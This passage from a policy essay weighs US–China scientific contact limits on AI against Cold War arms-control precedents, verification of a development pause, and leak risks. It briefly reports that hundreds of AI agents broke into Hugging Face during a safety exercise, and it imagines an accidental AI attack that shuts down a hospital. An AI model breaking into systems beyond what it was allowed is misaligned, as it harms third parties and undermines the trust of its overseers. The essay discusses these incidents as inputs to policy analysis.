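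Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had called for human control before some of these statements. The similar wording is only weak evidence that they influenced anyone, because officials could have got the idea from their own advisers, from published papers or from each other. Because the argument can spread in these other ways, contact restrictions would probably slow it less than they did in 1964. Chinese officials can read the American case online, but reading it does not let them question the author the way Shchukin questioned Rathjens in Moscow.

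Personal contact may be more useful for judging intent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave VOA the example of a similar accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in China, Beijing would have to decide whether the attack was an accident. The best evidence would be the developer's logs, which the company would probably not want to hand over. Chinese engineers who already knew the Americans' testing methods could judge the explanation better than officials relying on a short notice.

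Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would probably need technical staff and that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought that dialogue could build confidence but that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. Both views are plausible, but the channel is too new to test them.

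### The case for limits

Know-how in microchip manufacturing takes a long time to learn, but a useful discovery in AI can be simple enough to explain over dinner. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. They published this, but a company that had kept it secret could have lost its advantage through one remark to a competitor.

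Safety research can reveal how to make AI models more capable. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make the models safer, and this training has also made them perform better. Much frontier AI research would probably meet the Corson panel's conditions for restriction, except where Chinese companies can already do comparable work.

A leak matters more when the leader is only slightly ahead. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. If a company leads its rival by that much, a hint that saves the rival three months of work would erase between a quarter and all of that lead. But the rival would probably catch up within a year even without the hint, so the case for secrecy is strongest for governments that expect the next year to be decisive.

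A trained model is also a file that a thief can copy. Soviet engineers with a stolen bomb design still had to produce the plutonium, while someone with a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it. But thieves can copy the file over the internet, so good computer security protects models much better than visa rules do.

Rivals could also use talks to gain time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development as a game between two countries. The follower catches up through its own research and by learning from the leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so with each month that passes, a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. A government that planned to cheat could agree to a pause and then drag out the talks on how to monitor it.

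Gan's model also provides an argument for contact between scientists. The pause holds until month 25.5 if both countries do matching safety research that the other can verify, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Still, joint research on verification could plausibly make monitoring cheaper. A deadline would also protect against stalling better than a travel ban, because diplomats can stall without scientists present.

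### Where the Cold War is a poor guide

Evangelista points out that unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, while contact between Americans and Chinese is so extensive that meetings of arms-control scientists are less "special". A meeting cancelled in 1962 might have been the only chance to discuss its subject that year, whereas an AI researcher who misses one conference can often find another.

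American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in China since 1998, whereas no American company had a comparable one in Soviet Moscow. In 2015, a team at the Microsoft laboratory introduced a neural network design that greatly advanced AI.

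This abundance is of limited help because companies hold much of the knowledge an agreement would need. A Cold War government could send its own weapons scientists to Geneva, but the US government would first have to persuade or compel a company to release its engineers and records. Evangelista also asks whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had, and leaves the question open.

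AI is also harder to monitor from a distance than nuclear testing, because a training run gives off no signal comparable to seismic waves. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods. Most agreements on AI would therefore need data from the other side, as the comprehensive test ban did, so secrecy could harm them more than it harmed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

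China also has less economic reason to stop than the Soviet Union did. Evangelista notes that the Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, while China's is growing relative to America's. The cost of a race was probably one of the Soviet Union's main reasons for limiting missile defences, and it may matter less to China.

### A rough estimate from joint papers

Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese researchers write 10,000 AI papers together each year. In a mild case, new limits would reduce that number by 10 percent (1,000 papers), about as much as citations fell for American life scientists with Chinese co-authors after 2018. In a severe case, the limits would reduce it by 80 percent (8,000 papers), roughly the fall in activity under the US–Soviet science agreements after 1979.

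Few of those papers would be relevant to an agreement. If one in 50 is about AI safety, and one in ten of the safety papers is about verification, the loss is 2 to 16 verification papers a year. These shares are guesses too, but they show that the total number of papers lost is a poor measure of the effect on an agreement.

Even the smaller number could be misleading. One paper on estimating computing from power use might be more useful than all the others combined, or Americans might have written it without Chinese co-authors. The count also leaves out company engineers who are not allowed to publish, so limits on the people who matter most might barely change it. Thousands of papers could also disappear while a few key people kept meeting, as scientists did in the academies' arms-control talks after 1980.

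### Blanket and narrow limits

A blanket limit on contact applies to a group of people, such as all senior staff at AI companies, whatever they plan to discuss. A narrow limit could protect only particular information, such as model files, unpublished training methods and tests that reveal weaknesses in computer networks, and leave researchers free to discuss verification and how to report incidents.

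Even people who want to keep China out of frontier AI can accept exceptions of this kind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project that would exclude China and restrict its access to advanced chips, but could still share information with rivals and perhaps admit inspectors, under very high security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a far more cooperative aim, but also starts with shared information and early research on verification.

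Narrow limits have two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide what is sensitive, and researchers who are unsure what is allowed may avoid contact altogether, as some American scientists with Chinese colleagues did after 2018. Clear written exemptions for verification research would reduce this problem. Second, narrow limits cannot stop an engineer from taking his knowledge to a job abroad. The Chinese government reportedly worries about American recruiters, and a travel rule addresses that worry, but it also keeps the same engineer away from technical meetings.

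The benefits of contact probably outweigh the risk of leaks in verification research. Secrecy is reasonable for unpublished training methods, and companies have their own reasons to impose it. Blanket limits do more harm because they stop discussion of both. Governments can waive these limits quickly once they want an agreement, but engineers may need years of joint work to build a monitoring device that either side would trust.
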